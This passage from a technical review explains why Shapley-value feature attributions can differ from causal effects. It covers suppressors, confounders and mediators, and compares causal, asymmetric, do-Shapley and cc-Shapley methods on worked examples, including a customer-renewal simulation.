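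A suppressor's weight can also be positive, or larger than that of the informative feature. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues chose two conditions that differ only in the average of the first channel. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, to make the best use of the correlation between their noise. Adding the second channel raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92. The second channel varies much less than the first, so its credits are smaller despite its larger weight. With weights of 1 and 2, the marginal credits have standard deviations of 1.81 and 0.77.

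Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example that readers could easily misinterpret. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for every unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the average breakfast contains 60 units of carbohydrate.

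Suppose the glucose reading is 129. The probability of diabetes is then 15% after an average breakfast, 91% after one of 35 units and 0.3% after one of 85 units. A large breakfast already accounts for most of the reading, so it gets a negative credit, although eating it doesn't protect anyone from diabetes. Glucose is a common effect of breakfast and diabetes, so the two become correlated when we hold glucose fixed. Martin and Haufe note that a feature that actually lowers the risk could also get a negative credit, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

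Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive general formulas for a suppressor's credit. The outcome y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is y plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best linear classifier then has the weights

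$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

where α is a positive scaling factor. The marginal credit of the suppressor is its weight times its value:

$$\phi_2^{\text{marg}} = -\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2.$$

Its conditional credit is

$$\phi_2^{\text{cond}} = \frac{\alpha c}{2}\Big(c\,h(x_1) - \frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\Big),$$

where h(x1) is the expected noise in the first feature given its value. Both credits vanish for every case only if the two noises are uncorrelated, when the classifier doesn't use the second feature at all. The conditional version halves the term in x2 but adds a term in x1, so the credit of a feature unrelated to the outcome depends partly on the value of the informative one. With c = 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71.

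Wilming and colleagues found that several other common methods also credit the suppressor, including permutation importance, partial dependence plots and LIME, which approximates a model locally with a linear one. The methods that gave it exactly zero use the association between each feature and the outcome or the model's output. One of these, proposed earlier by Haufe and colleagues, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For x1 − x2, the covariances are 1 and 0 when s and d have variance 1, so the suppressor x2 gets zero, as desired. For the model X1 + 3Z in the running example, however, they are 5 for X1 and 4 for both X2 and Z, so the method that corrects for suppressors gives X2 as much importance as the confounder Z.

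Requiring a feature to be associated with the outcome can also hide a real cause. If the equation for the outcome is changed to Y = X1 − 2Z plus noise of variance 1, the covariance of X1 with Y is 2 − 2 = 0. The two are then independent, yet X1 has a coefficient of 1 in the model that includes Z. If Z is a confounder, X1 has an effect of 1 that the confounding hides. If Z is a mediator, the direct and indirect effects of X1 cancel. The data are also consistent with Z being a common effect, Z = X1/2 − Y/3 plus noise of variance 1/6, in which case X1 is a pure suppressor, like the breakfast in the earlier example.

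Looking at features one at a time can also miss features that are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two independent coin flips. They code the flips as 0 and 1, which leaves each flip somewhat informative on its own. The argument works if the values are −1 and 1, because then neither flip alone helps to predict the product, but the two together determine it.

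In image models, attributions may not even separate informative features from uninformative ones. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained neural networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the animal. In a second version, half of the photographs of each animal had the watermark, and in a third, none did.

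On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, networks trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals. Five attribution methods, one of them an approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, highlighted the watermark even in networks trained on pictures without it. Whether the watermark had been informative made little difference to the explanations, accounting for at most 3% of the variation in its relative importance. These methods are cruder than exact Shapley values, and their maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, so the failure is partly due to the methods and not only to the missing causal information.

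### Shapley values and conditional independence

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, asked what a Shapley value implies about a causal graph. They used Shapley values to divide credit for a model's overall accuracy among its features, with the best possible model for each set of features. They also assumed that the data contain only the independences that the graph implies. Under these conditions, adding a feature to a set improves accuracy exactly when the feature is still associated with the outcome given that set.

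The separate terms of the Shapley sum are therefore informative. A feature has a direct arrow to or from the outcome if and only if it adds something to every possible set of other features. In the running example, using the explained variances from earlier, the terms are:

| Features already known | Added by X1 | Added by X2 | Added by Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 8 | 16 |
| X1 | – | 1.5 | 4.5 |
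| X2 | 6 | – | 8 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | – |
| The other two | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The zeros rule out an arrow between X2 and Y. All the entries for X1 and Z are positive, so both are directly connected to Y. The entries don't show the direction of the arrows, and they are the same when Z is an effect of Y. Averaging them into a single Shapley value also hides which variables are directly connected to Y, since the shares of 5.67, 2.92 and 8.42 are all positive.

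Ma and Tourani also prove that one feature gets more credit than another if the first makes the second redundant but not vice versa, as Z does with X2. The printed theorem requires only that the weaker feature be independent of the outcome given the stronger one, but the proof requires this to hold whatever other features are also known. An example with a suppressor, d, shows why the cases differ. Let Y = t + r, where t has variance 0.1 and r has variance 1, and let the features be t, an independent disturbance d of variance 1, and x1 = Y + d. Given t, d is independent of Y, so by the printed theorem t would get more credit. But d is very useful once x1 is known, and it gets 0.25 units of explained variance while t gets 0.05.

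Two further examples show how much credit can differ from causal importance. In the first, A, B and C are equally strong causes of the outcome, and a fourth feature, S, is their sum plus its own noise. S is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome, and it adds no information about the outcome once A, B and C are known. It still receives 0.255 of the explained share of the variance, compared with 0.165 for each real cause, because it summarizes all three.

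In the second example, C affects two yes-or-no variables, A and B, which in turn affect the outcome. The outcome usually occurs when A and B match and usually doesn't when they differ. Predictions from A alone or B alone are correct 52.5% of the time, compared with about 82% from C and 90% from A and B together. C gets a credit of 0.22, more than the combined credit of A and B, which get 0.09 each. Yet dropping C from a model that includes A and B doesn't reduce its accuracy. Ma and Tourani point out that these examples show what can happen, and leave open how often it happens in real data.

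### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists know the same problem from ordinary regression. The second table in a medical paper often lists the coefficient of every variable in one regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn against reading all of these coefficients as the same kind of effect.

In their example, researchers want to know how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the regression includes them. If age affects smoking, and both affect HIV status, the three coefficients mean different things. The HIV coefficient describes the total effect of HIV on stroke risk. The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect smoking has through HIV, and the age coefficient leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

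The model X1 + 3Z has the same structure when Z is a confounder. The coefficient of X1 is its total effect, while the coefficient of Z is only its direct effect, because the model holds X1 fixed. Getting both total effects takes two regressions. Regressing Y on X1 and Z gives 1 for X1, and regressing Y on Z alone gives 4 for Z. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page, concludes that one can usually read at most one coefficient in a regression as a total effect.

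The other coefficients may not describe any effect at all. Westreich and Greenland add an unrecorded variable that affects smoking and stroke but not HIV. The coefficient of HIV remains correct, because holding smoking and age fixed still removes its confounding. The coefficient of smoking now includes some of the unrecorded variable's influence. The coefficient of age does too, because smoking is a common effect of age and the unrecorded variable, and holding smoking fixed makes its two causes correlated.

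Suppose we change the running example so that half of Z's variance comes from an unrecorded variable U, and Y = X1 + Z + 4U plus noise. Since the best guess of U is Z/2, the fitted model is again X1 + 3Z. The coefficient of X1 still equals the effect of X1. The coefficient of Z is 3, but Z's direct effect is now 1 and its total effect is 2.

In *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy*, Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues (2018) report that the practice remains common. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says that the coefficients of adjustment variables are not worth reporting in a study of one exposure's effect.

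A chart of Shapley values makes the same mistake easy, because it shows every feature on one scale and usually doesn't single out one whose effect the model was designed to estimate. For total effects, the problem is unavoidable because the credits must add up to the prediction's distance from the average. For the person in the running example, moving X1 from its mean to 1 changes the expected outcome by 1, and moving Z from its mean to 1 changes it by 4. These effects add up to 5 because the part of Z's effect that passes through X1 is counted twice, but the prediction is only 4 units from the average. No set of credits that adds up to 4 can report every total effect.

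### When a credit does match an effect

A marginal credit in a linear model can equal a causal effect, namely the change in the expected outcome if someone moved the feature from its mean to its actual value. This holds for the total effect of a feature if the analyst has fitted the model by least squares to enough accurately measured data, and if:

- The effects are linear, and the effect of the feature doesn't depend on the values of the others.
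- The outcome does not affect any feature in the model, directly or indirectly.
- With the other features fixed, the only remaining reason for the feature and the outcome to vary together is the effect of the feature on the outcome.
- No other feature in the model lies on a causal path from the feature to the outcome, or is a consequence of a variable on such a path.

Most of the examples fail one of these conditions:

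| Feature and model | Coefficient | Total effect | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, with Z a confounder in the model | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Z, in the same model | 3 | 4 | The model holds X1 fixed, which is on a path from Z to Y |
| X1, with Z a confounder and missing | 2 | 1 | Confounding remains |
| X1 as the only feature, with Z a mediator | 2.5 | 2.5 | Nothing |
| X1, with Z a mediator in the model | 1 | 2.5 | The model holds the mediator fixed |
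| X1 with X2, with Z a mediator and missing | 2 | 2.5 | X2 is a consequence of the mediator |
| X1, with Z a common effect in the model | 1 | 2.5 | The outcome affects Z |
| x2 in the model x1 − x2 | −1 | 0 | The signal, which is the outcome here, affects x1 |

Direct effects don't require the fourth condition, but the third must hold for every feature in the model for all the credits to be valid. In the running example, the model with Z meets this requirement when Z is a confounder or a mediator, and its credits of 1, 0 and 3 are correct as direct effects.

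Conditional credits generally match these effects only if the features are also independent. In the model X1 + 3Z, which meets every condition for direct effects, the conditional credit of X2 is still 1.58.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove a related result for models that need not be linear. They change one feature in the model while keeping the others at their actual values, and average the change in the prediction over the data. This average is nonzero for every direct cause of the outcome and for no other feature, provided that no variable is missing, the outcome affects none of the features, the model reproduces the probabilities exactly, and the data contain only the independences that the graph implies. The result identifies the direct causes but not the size of their effects, and it requires much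 less knowledge than a full causal graph. For example, biologists know that genes come before a protein, even if they don't know how the genes affect one another.

When direct causes are missing, Cheng and colleagues accept a proxy as a suitable substitute. By that standard, the coefficient of X2 in the model 2X1 + X2 would count as correct. This may be good enough for judging whether a model has picked up roughly the right information, but raising X2 would still not change the outcome.

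A feature can also get a nonzero attribution without being a cause of the outcome or a substitute for one. One kind affects a proxy of the missing cause, as the disturbance d affects x1 in the example with two channels. The analyst can detect such features by testing whether they are independent of the outcome, provided that no effects happen to cancel. This test does not help with X2, which is associated with the outcome, and it can't show whether Z is a confounder or a mediator. For that, the analyst needs to know whether X1 affects Z or Z affects X1.

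## Shapley values computed with a causal graph

An analyst who knows whether X1 affects Z or Z affects X1 can build this knowledge into the explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function so that the unknown features respond to the known ones as they would in the world. Related methods apply the same idea to the outcome instead of the prediction, or treat the explained feature differently from the others. All of these methods need at least part of a causal graph, and an unrecorded confounder causes problems for each of them, though not always the same ones.

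### Setting the known features

The causal value function is

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

To calculate it, we set the features in S to this person's values, remove the arrows that enter them, let the other features change according to the graph, and average the model's predictions. The marginal version leaves the other features at their population distribution, and the conditional version updates them based on any statistical association with the features in S. The causal version updates a feature only if something in S affects it.

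If the model is X1 + 3Z and Z is a confounder, setting X1 to 1 leaves the average of Z at 0, so the expected prediction is 1. Setting Z to 1 raises the average of X1 to 1, so the expected prediction is 1 + 3 = 4. If Z is instead a mediator, as in the alternative equations that produce the same data, setting X1 to 1 raises the average of Z to 1/2 and the expected prediction to 2.5. Setting Z to 1 leaves the average of X1 at 0, so the expected prediction is 3.

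| Features set | Expected prediction if Z is a confounder | Expected prediction if Z is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Z | 4 | 3 |
| X1 and Z | 4 | 4 |

X2 has no effect on X1 or Z in either graph, and the model ignores it, so adding X2 to any of these sets changes nothing and its credit is 0. The credits of X1 and Z are averages over two orders, X1 before Z and Z before X1. If Z is a confounder, X1 adds 1 in the first order and 0 in the second, for a credit of 0.5, and Z adds 3 and 4, for a credit of 3.5. If Z is a mediator, X1 adds 2.5 and 1, for a credit of 1.75, and Z adds 1.5 and 3, for a credit of 2.25.

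The conditional version gave X2 a credit of 1.58 in this model as a proxy for Z. Using the causal graph removes that credit. The credits also differ between the two columns, although the data and the model are the same in both. Marginal and conditional credits would be identical across the columns because they depend only on the data and the model.

Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, proposed the same value function in the same year. Basu distinguishes the question "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?" from "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" Marginal values answer the first, since they cover only the features the model uses. Suppose genes affect whether people smoke, and the model uses smoking but not genes. Marginal values give genes no credit, while causal values give them part of the credit for smoking.

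### Direct and indirect effects

When a feature joins the known ones, the expected prediction can change for two reasons. The model receives the feature's actual value instead of a range of possible values, which Heskes and colleagues call the direct effect. The features that are still unknown may also respond to the new value, which is the indirect effect. For a linear model, the contribution of feature i when it joins the set S is

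$$\underbrace{\beta_i\big(x_i - E[X_i\mid do(x_S)]\big)}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{k}\beta_k\big(E[X_k\mid do(x_{S\cup\{i\}})] - E[X_k\mid do(x_S)]\big)}_{\text{indirect}},$$

where the sum runs over the features that are still unknown. Averaging each part over the orders splits every credit in two:

| | Direct, Z a confounder | Indirect, Z a confounder | Direct, Z a mediator | Indirect, Z a mediator |
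|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 |

Marginal values consist only of direct effects, because setting one input never changes the distribution of the others.

When Z is a confounder, raising X1 from its mean to 1 raises the outcome by 1, but the direct part of X1's credit is only 0.5 because the baseline changes. Once we have set Z to 1, the expected value of X1 is already 1, so this person's actual value adds nothing.

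Causal Shapley values don't report total effects either. When Z is a confounder, the total effects are 1 for X1 and 4 for Z, which exceed the 4 available units by 1, so the method subtracts 0.5 from each. X1's causal credit of 0.5 is therefore too low as a measure of its effect, while its marginal credit of 1 is correct. In the mediator graph, the total effects are 2.5 for X1 and 3 for Z, which exceed 4 by 1.5, so 0.75 is subtracted from each.

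### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already used causal knowledge in another way. They keep the conditional value function but average only over the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, under which two equally informative features get equal credit. Frye and colleagues consider that an advantage because, when one feature completely determines another, a user might want the first to get all the credit.

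If Z is a confounder in the running example, it comes first and gets 4, its total effect. X1 and X2 get nothing, because the expected prediction is already 4 once we know z = 1. If Z is a mediator, X1 comes first and gets 2.5, its total effect, and Z gets the remaining 1.5. A variable later in the order gets credit only for how much its own value changes the prediction expected from its causes.

The method can work with very little causal knowledge. To explain a neural network that predicts high incomes in the US census data, Frye and colleagues required only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional credit but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network used. Frye and colleagues attribute roughly 3% of the accuracy to sex, which is substantial because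 the network was right 85% of the time and always predicting a low income would have been right 76% of the time.

The drawback of asymmetric Shapley values is that they are sensitive to the order of the features. In an example by Heskes and colleagues, a model returns 1 if exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The average prediction is 1/2, so when the model returns 1, each coin gets a credit of 1/4. If the analyst draws an arrow from the first coin to the second, even though the first has no effect on the second, the asymmetric credits change to 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each because they still average over both orders.

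### Four structures with one distribution

To compare the versions, Heskes and colleagues construct four causal structures that all give two features, X1 and X2, the same joint distribution. The model uses only X2, which is correlated with X1. In the first structure, X1 affects X2. For example, the season (X1) affects the temperature (X2), and the model predicts bike rentals from the temperature. In the second, X2 affects X1, as when a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season (X2) and ignores the temperature (X1). Their example for the other two is obesity and sleep apnea, which might share a hidden genetic cause or make each other worse.

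Suppose that the model simply returns X2, that x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, that both means are 0, and that X2 is higher by 1/2 on average for each unit of X1. The prediction of 2 can then be divided in three ways. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a talk by one of the co-authors, sets out which version produces which division. In the numbers of this example, the credits of X1 and X2 are:

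| Version | X1 affects X2 | X2 affects X1 | Hidden common cause | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 1.75 | 0.25, 1.75 | 0.25, 1.75 | 0.25, 1.75 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 | 0.25, 1.75 | 0.25, 1.75 |
| Causal | 0.25, 1.75 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.25, 1.75 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.25, 1.75 |

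Changing X1 would change the prediction only in the first and last structures, and only the two causal versions give X1 credit in exactly those cases. The asymmetric method of Frye and colleagues gives the wrong credits when the features have a hidden common cause, because neither feature comes before the other and the method then gives the ordinary conditional credits.

Heskes and colleagues object to the marginal version because it ignores root causes, variables such as the season or a genetic marker that act mainly through other features. They appeal to norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C., using data from 2011 and 2012. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, which is cool for October but warm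 for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. The marginal explanations for the two days were nearly identical and gave most of the credit to temperature. The causal explanations differed between the days and divided the credit between temperature and season. The asymmetric explanations put most of the emphasis on season.

When X2 affects Z in the running example's graph, X2 has a total effect of 2 per unit but a marginal credit of 0. Its causal credit is 1.83. Someone who relied on the marginal explanation to find out where a high prediction came from would miss an important cause.

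The objection is weaker against Janzing and colleagues, who defend marginal values as a description of how the model responds to its inputs. If a lender's software ignores X2, a marginal value of zero for X2 describes the software correctly, whatever effects X2 has in the world. Heskes and colleagues also draw on theories of how people explain events, but they leave it to future user studies to test whether readers prefer or understand the causal explanations.

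### Explaining a biased model

Now suppose that Z is an unrecorded confounder. The model is 2X1 + X2, and a correct graph shows that a hidden variable affects both features and that neither feature affects the other. Setting X1 to 1 leaves the average of X2 at 0, so the expected prediction is 2. Setting X2 to 2 leaves the average of X1 at 0, so the expected prediction is also 2. Setting both gives 4, so the causal credits are 2 and 2, the same as the marginal credits.

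X2 gets half the credit even though the analyst may know that it has no effect on the outcome. The method uses the graph to calculate how the features affect one another, then passes the results to the fitted model. That model's coefficients already include the effect of Z, and the calculation does not correct them.

An analyst who doesn't know the full graph can still use the method. Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst to put the features into groups in causal order and to state, for each group, whether the remaining correlations come from a hidden common cause or from features affecting one another. The software in *shapr* (2025) takes the same two inputs. When all features are in a single group, the method gives the marginal version if they share a hidden common cause and the conditional version if they affect one another. An analyst who chose the wrong option for X1 and X2 would report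 1.25 and 2.75 instead of 2 and 2, and both pairs are far from the actual effects.

The same problem can arise when no variable is missing. If Z is a common effect of X1 and Y, setting X1 to 1 raises the average of Z to 1/2, and setting Z does not change X1. The causal credits are therefore the same as in the mediator graph, 1.75 for X1 and 2.25 for Z, although Z now has no effect on the outcome. Basu warns that a feature irrelevant to the outcome can have a large causal credit because the model uses it.

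### Dividing the outcome instead of the prediction

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, take the model out of the value function and use the outcome itself:

$$v_{\text{do}}(S) = E\big[Y\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

The resulting credits are called do-Shapley values. The motivating example is a video streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors contribute to keeping its customers. The company is interested in what its customers actually do, rather than what a model predicts they will do.

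Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only credits that meet four requirements. The credits must add up to the expected outcome when all the features are set, minus the average outcome. A variable with no effect in any context must get nothing. Two variables with the same effect in every context must get the same credit. The sum of the credits in any group of variables should approximate the effect of setting that group, in a weighted least-squares sense.

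In the running example, do-Shapley values equal causal Shapley values when Z is recorded and is a confounder or a mediator, because the coefficients of X1 + 3Z then match the direct effects on the outcome. In other cases they part ways:

| Role of Z | Causal Shapley values of the prediction | do-Shapley values of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded confounder | X1 0.5, X2 0, Z 3.5 | X1 0.5, X2 0, Z 3.5 |
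| Recorded mediator | X1 1.75, X2 0, Z 2.25 | X1 1.75, X2 0, Z 2.25 |
| Recorded common effect of X1 and Y | X1 1.75, X2 0, Z 2.25 | X1 2.5, X2 0, Z 0 |
| Hidden confounder | X1 2, X2 2 | X1 1, X2 0 |

The last row follows from the equations. Setting X1 to 1 makes the expected outcome 1, with or without an intervention on X2, and setting X2 alone leaves it at 0. X1 therefore gets a credit of 1 and X2 gets 0, which are the true effects of moving each feature from its mean to this person's value. The credits add up to 1, although the model predicts 4 for this person. The other 3 units come from using x1 and x2 to infer Z, and changing X1 or X2 would not produce them.

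### Why the data cannot supply the answer

We could fill in the last row only because we know the equations. An analyst who has only X1, X2 and Y cannot calculate it, even with unlimited data and a correct graph. Suppose that the noise in the original equation for Y has variance 1, and compare these equations, in which U is a hidden normal variable with variance 0.8:

$$X_1 = U + \text{noise of variance } 1.2, \qquad X_2 = 1.25\,U + \text{noise of variance } 0.75,$$
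$$Y = 1.5\,X_1 + 2.5\,U + \text{noise of variance } 2.5.$$

The graph is the same as before, with U in place of Z. X1, X2 and Y also have the same variances and covariances, and since everything is normal, they have the same joint distribution. But raising X1 by one unit now raises Y by 1.5, and the do-Shapley values are 1.5 and 0. The graph and data on the three recorded variables are therefore not enough to determine which pair of credits is right.

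*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case. A feature X always equals a hidden variable U. In one world Y = X − U + noise, and in the other Y is noise alone. The data look the same in both worlds because X and U always cancel in the first. Yet raising X by one unit through an outside intervention would raise Y by one unit in the first world and leave it unchanged in the second.

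Statisticians call an effect identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it. Do-Shapley values use the effects of every possible set of features, so checking them one by one would take 2^d tests for d features. Jung and colleagues showed that these effects are all identifiable if no feature is linked, through a chain of hidden common causes, to a variable that it directly affects. This condition is quick to check, but X1 fails it because X1 affects Y and shares the hidden cause Z with it. A hidden variable that affected X1 and X2 but not Y would not violate the condition. Witter and colleagues later proved that all the credits are identifiable exactly when the effect of each single feature is, so d tests are enough. If a test fails, they suggest making further assumptions about the form of the equations or using an instrumental variable, which changes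 a feature but has no other connection with the outcome.

When the effects are identifiable, do-Shapley values can be estimated from observational data. Jung and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to 3V1 + 0.4V2 + V3 plus noise under three causal graphs and compared estimated feature rankings with the true do-Shapley ranking. The rank correlations were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 for their most robust estimator, and −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. The estimator combines two kinds of fitted model and still converges to the right answer if one of them is wrong, but it requires the correct graph, which the simulations supplied.

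### Observing one feature and setting the others

Do-Shapley values are of little use when the outcome affects the features, as a disease affects a test result. Setting the result of a blood test cannot give anyone diabetes, so the do-Shapley value of the test is zero, however informative it is. Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, to give credit to such features without giving it to suppressors. The credit of feature j is

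$$\phi_j^{\text{cc}} = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big(E[Y\mid x_j,\,do(x_S)] - E[Y\mid do(x_S)]\Big).$$

We observe the feature whose credit we want and set the features that serve as its context. In the example of breakfast before a diabetes test, observing the glucose reading makes breakfast and diabetes correlated. If we set the reading instead, it no longer depends on either of them, so it can't make them correlated.

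Take the patient with a glucose reading of 129 after a breakfast of 85 units of carbohydrate, whose probability of diabetes is 0.3%. Either fact alone would leave the probability at the average of 15%. For the reading, this is because 129 is exactly halfway between the average readings of patients with and without the disease. The various methods give these credits on the probability scale:

| Method | Glucose | Breakfast |
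|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | −0.07 | 0 |

Causal Shapley values make the large breakfast look even more protective than conditional ones do. They treat the model's output as an effect of both features, and the model lowers its prediction when the breakfast is larger. With cc-Shapley, breakfast still helps in interpreting the glucose reading, but the credit for that help goes to glucose. More generally, Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets no cc-Shapley credit if the graph implies that it is independent of the outcome, because setting other features cannot create a connection between the two.

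The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the change in the prediction. Here the probability falls by 0.15, but the values sum to −0.07. Martin and Haufe accept this because the method has to treat the explained feature differently from its context.

### Experiments with cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe first generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and an outcome, and drew 30,000 cases from each. They recovered the causal graphs from the data with an algorithm for linear systems with non-normal noise. They then looked at how the coefficient of one feature changed when they added a second feature as context. If the second feature was mainly a common effect on the paths between the first feature and the outcome, observing it usually moved the coefficient far from its value without context, while setting its value left the coefficient unchanged.

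The second experiment used simulated patients whose body mass index (BMI) raises their risk of diabetes. BMI and diabetes both raise two blood-sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values gave a high BMI negative credit, which a reader could easily take to mean that being overweight protects against diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of BMI is the same as its plain association with the disease. Under the simulation's equations, a BMI of 35 raises the probability of diabetes from about 13% to 27%, so its credit is about 0.14.

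The third experiment used measurements of eight proteins in human cells, for which biologists have a causal graph. The task was to predict the level of one, PKA, from the other seven. High levels of P38 often got negative Shapley values, and high levels of PKC got mixed or negative ones, although PKC on its own has a slightly positive association with PKA. With cc-Shapley, PKC's credit stayed slightly positive. The correct credits are unknown, and Martin and Haufe compared the two methods on cases generated from the same graph.

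All three experiments use the plain association between a feature and the outcome as the point of comparison. This comparison is a sensible way to detect bias from common effects, but it can't detect confounding, because the plain association already includes it.

In the running example, with Z recorded as a confounder and the graph correct, X2 adds 4 when it comes first, because people with x2 = 2 have an expected outcome of 4. After we set X1 to 1, observing x2 = 2 still raises the expected value of Z from 0 to 1 and the expected outcome from 1 to 4, so X2 adds 3. After we set Z, X2 adds nothing. X2 comes first in two of the six orders and directly after X1 in one, so its credit is (4 + 4 + 3)/6, or about 1.83. This is more than its conditional credit of 1.58, even though X2 has no effect on the outcome.

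X1 gets 1.25 and Z gets 3.5. X1's credit is also larger than its effect, because observing X1 gives information about Z in every order where Z comes later. Crediting X2 suits Martin and Haufe's aim of finding features that are informative about the outcome, but the same credit would mislead someone choosing what to change.

### The cost of a graph

Every method in this family depends on causal knowledge that may not be testable from the data. Three graphs fit the running example if there are no hidden variables and Y affects none of the features. Across these graphs, the causal credit ranges from 0.33 to 1.75 for X1, from 0 to 1.83 for X2, and from 1.83 to 3.5 for Z. An analyst who mistook a confounder for a mediator would report 1.75 for X1 instead of 0.5, and the credits would still add up to 4.

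Some researchers try to learn the graph from the data. Bucur mentions a study of tunnel boring machines that did so before computing causal Shapley values, and also *Causal SHAP* (2025), in which Ng and colleagues reweight ordinary Shapley values by estimated causal strengths. The algorithm in the first study, which Martin and Haufe also used, relies on non-normal noise to find the direction of the arrows, so it would not work in the running example, where every variable is normal. A more cautious approach is to repeat the calculation with several graphs. Bucur cites a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions that considered three plausible partial graphs. This shows how much the credits depend on the choice of graph, but only among the graphs considered.

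Shapley values based on a causal graph have become easier to compute. Jung and colleagues derive a separate formula for the effect of each set of features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) avoids deriving these formulas by fitting one causal model that follows the graph and using it to simulate every intervention. Witter and colleagues reduce the number of simulations further by finding sets that must have the same value. For example, if X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and only X3 affects the outcome directly, then X1 and X2 have no effect on the outcome once X3 is set, so the eight possible sets have only four distinct values.

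Witter and colleagues tested this on 156 data sets, where the number of distinct values was often far below the theoretical maximum. Once their method had evaluated all of them, its error fell to machine precision. These tests measured how accurately the method calculates the credits that a given graph implies. The true graphs were unknown, so they learned a graph from each data set and treated it as correct. They left the effect of a wrong graph to future work.

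The test for identifiability can't reveal a missing confounder either, because it uses only the graph the analyst has drawn. Suppose the analyst draws arrows from X1 and X2 to Y and attributes the correlation between the two features to a hidden variable that has no effect on Y. The do-Shapley values of this graph pass the test, but estimating them from the data gives 2 for each feature, when the true values are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2.

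## What happens when attributions are read as causal effects

The documentation of the shap software includes a simulation in which a company tries to learn why its customers renew their subscriptions. Dillon and colleagues wrote the equations that generated the data, so they could compare each feature's credit with its true effect. They discuss five features in detail, and the credit matches the true effect for only one.

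### Credit and effect in the subscriber simulation

The company has eight features for each of 10,000 customers. Dillon and colleagues used them to train XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, to predict who would renew. The model has no access to how much a customer needs the product or how many bugs the customer runs into. Product need is a hidden confounder because it strongly affects renewal and also affects discounts, bug reports and usage.

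To find a feature's true effect, they reran the simulation with that feature fixed at one value after another and recorded how many customers renewed.

| Feature | As the feature rises, its credit | True effect on renewal | Reason for the match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rises | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs and renew more often |
| Discount | Falls | Small increase | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
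| Advertising | Rises | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Sales calls | Rises too little | Increase | Another feature, interactions with the customer, takes much of the credit |
| Economy | Rises about as it should | Increase | It is independent of all the other causes |

The published equations show how much product need distorts the credit given to discounts. Customers with a need of 1 get an average discount of 19%, and customers with a need of −1 get 31%. All else equal, that gap in need multiplies the odds of renewal by about 12, while raising the discount from 0 to the maximum of 50% multiplies them by only 1.19. If the discount were the only feature in a linear model of the log odds, its coefficient would change from 0.35 to about −8, according to the omitted-variable formula.

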